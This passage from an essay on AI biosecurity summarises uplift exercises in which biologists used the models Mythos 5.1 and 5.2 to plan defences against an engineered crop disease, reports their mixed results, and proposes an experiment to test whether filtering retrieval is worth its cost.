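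Newer models appear to help more, although the evidence is weaker. In one of Anthropic's exercises with Mythos 5.1, five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists from the general biologists, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an account of a similar exercise with the next version. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Claude Opus 5.5. In one of the exercise's two scenarios, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have completed the task in the time available without the model. These figures are guesses about what people could have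 done without the model, and neither account describes a comparison group with only a search engine.

The same exercises also showed limits to the help these models give. In the later exercise, no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 highly capable at reviewing literature but poor at judging which technical details mattered. One of the three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1 gave it 0, meaning it was no better than a simple web search. The biology experts' median rating was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Reviewers also found that some doses and yields were guesses. People who knew enough to challenge the model caught such errors more often, while others carried them into their plans, so a novice may get less help than a polished answer suggests.

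The argument from search engines seems right about a single document that a user could find and understand alone, but wrong about tasks that involve selecting and combining many documents, which is where current models are strongest. None of these trials isolates the contribution of retrieval, because the models already held a great deal of biology in their weights. An experiment could isolate it by comparing people who use only a search engine, people who use a filtered model with search, and people who use the same model without search. If the filtered model with search helped people much more than the search engine did, screening the index would be worth losing many harmless documents.
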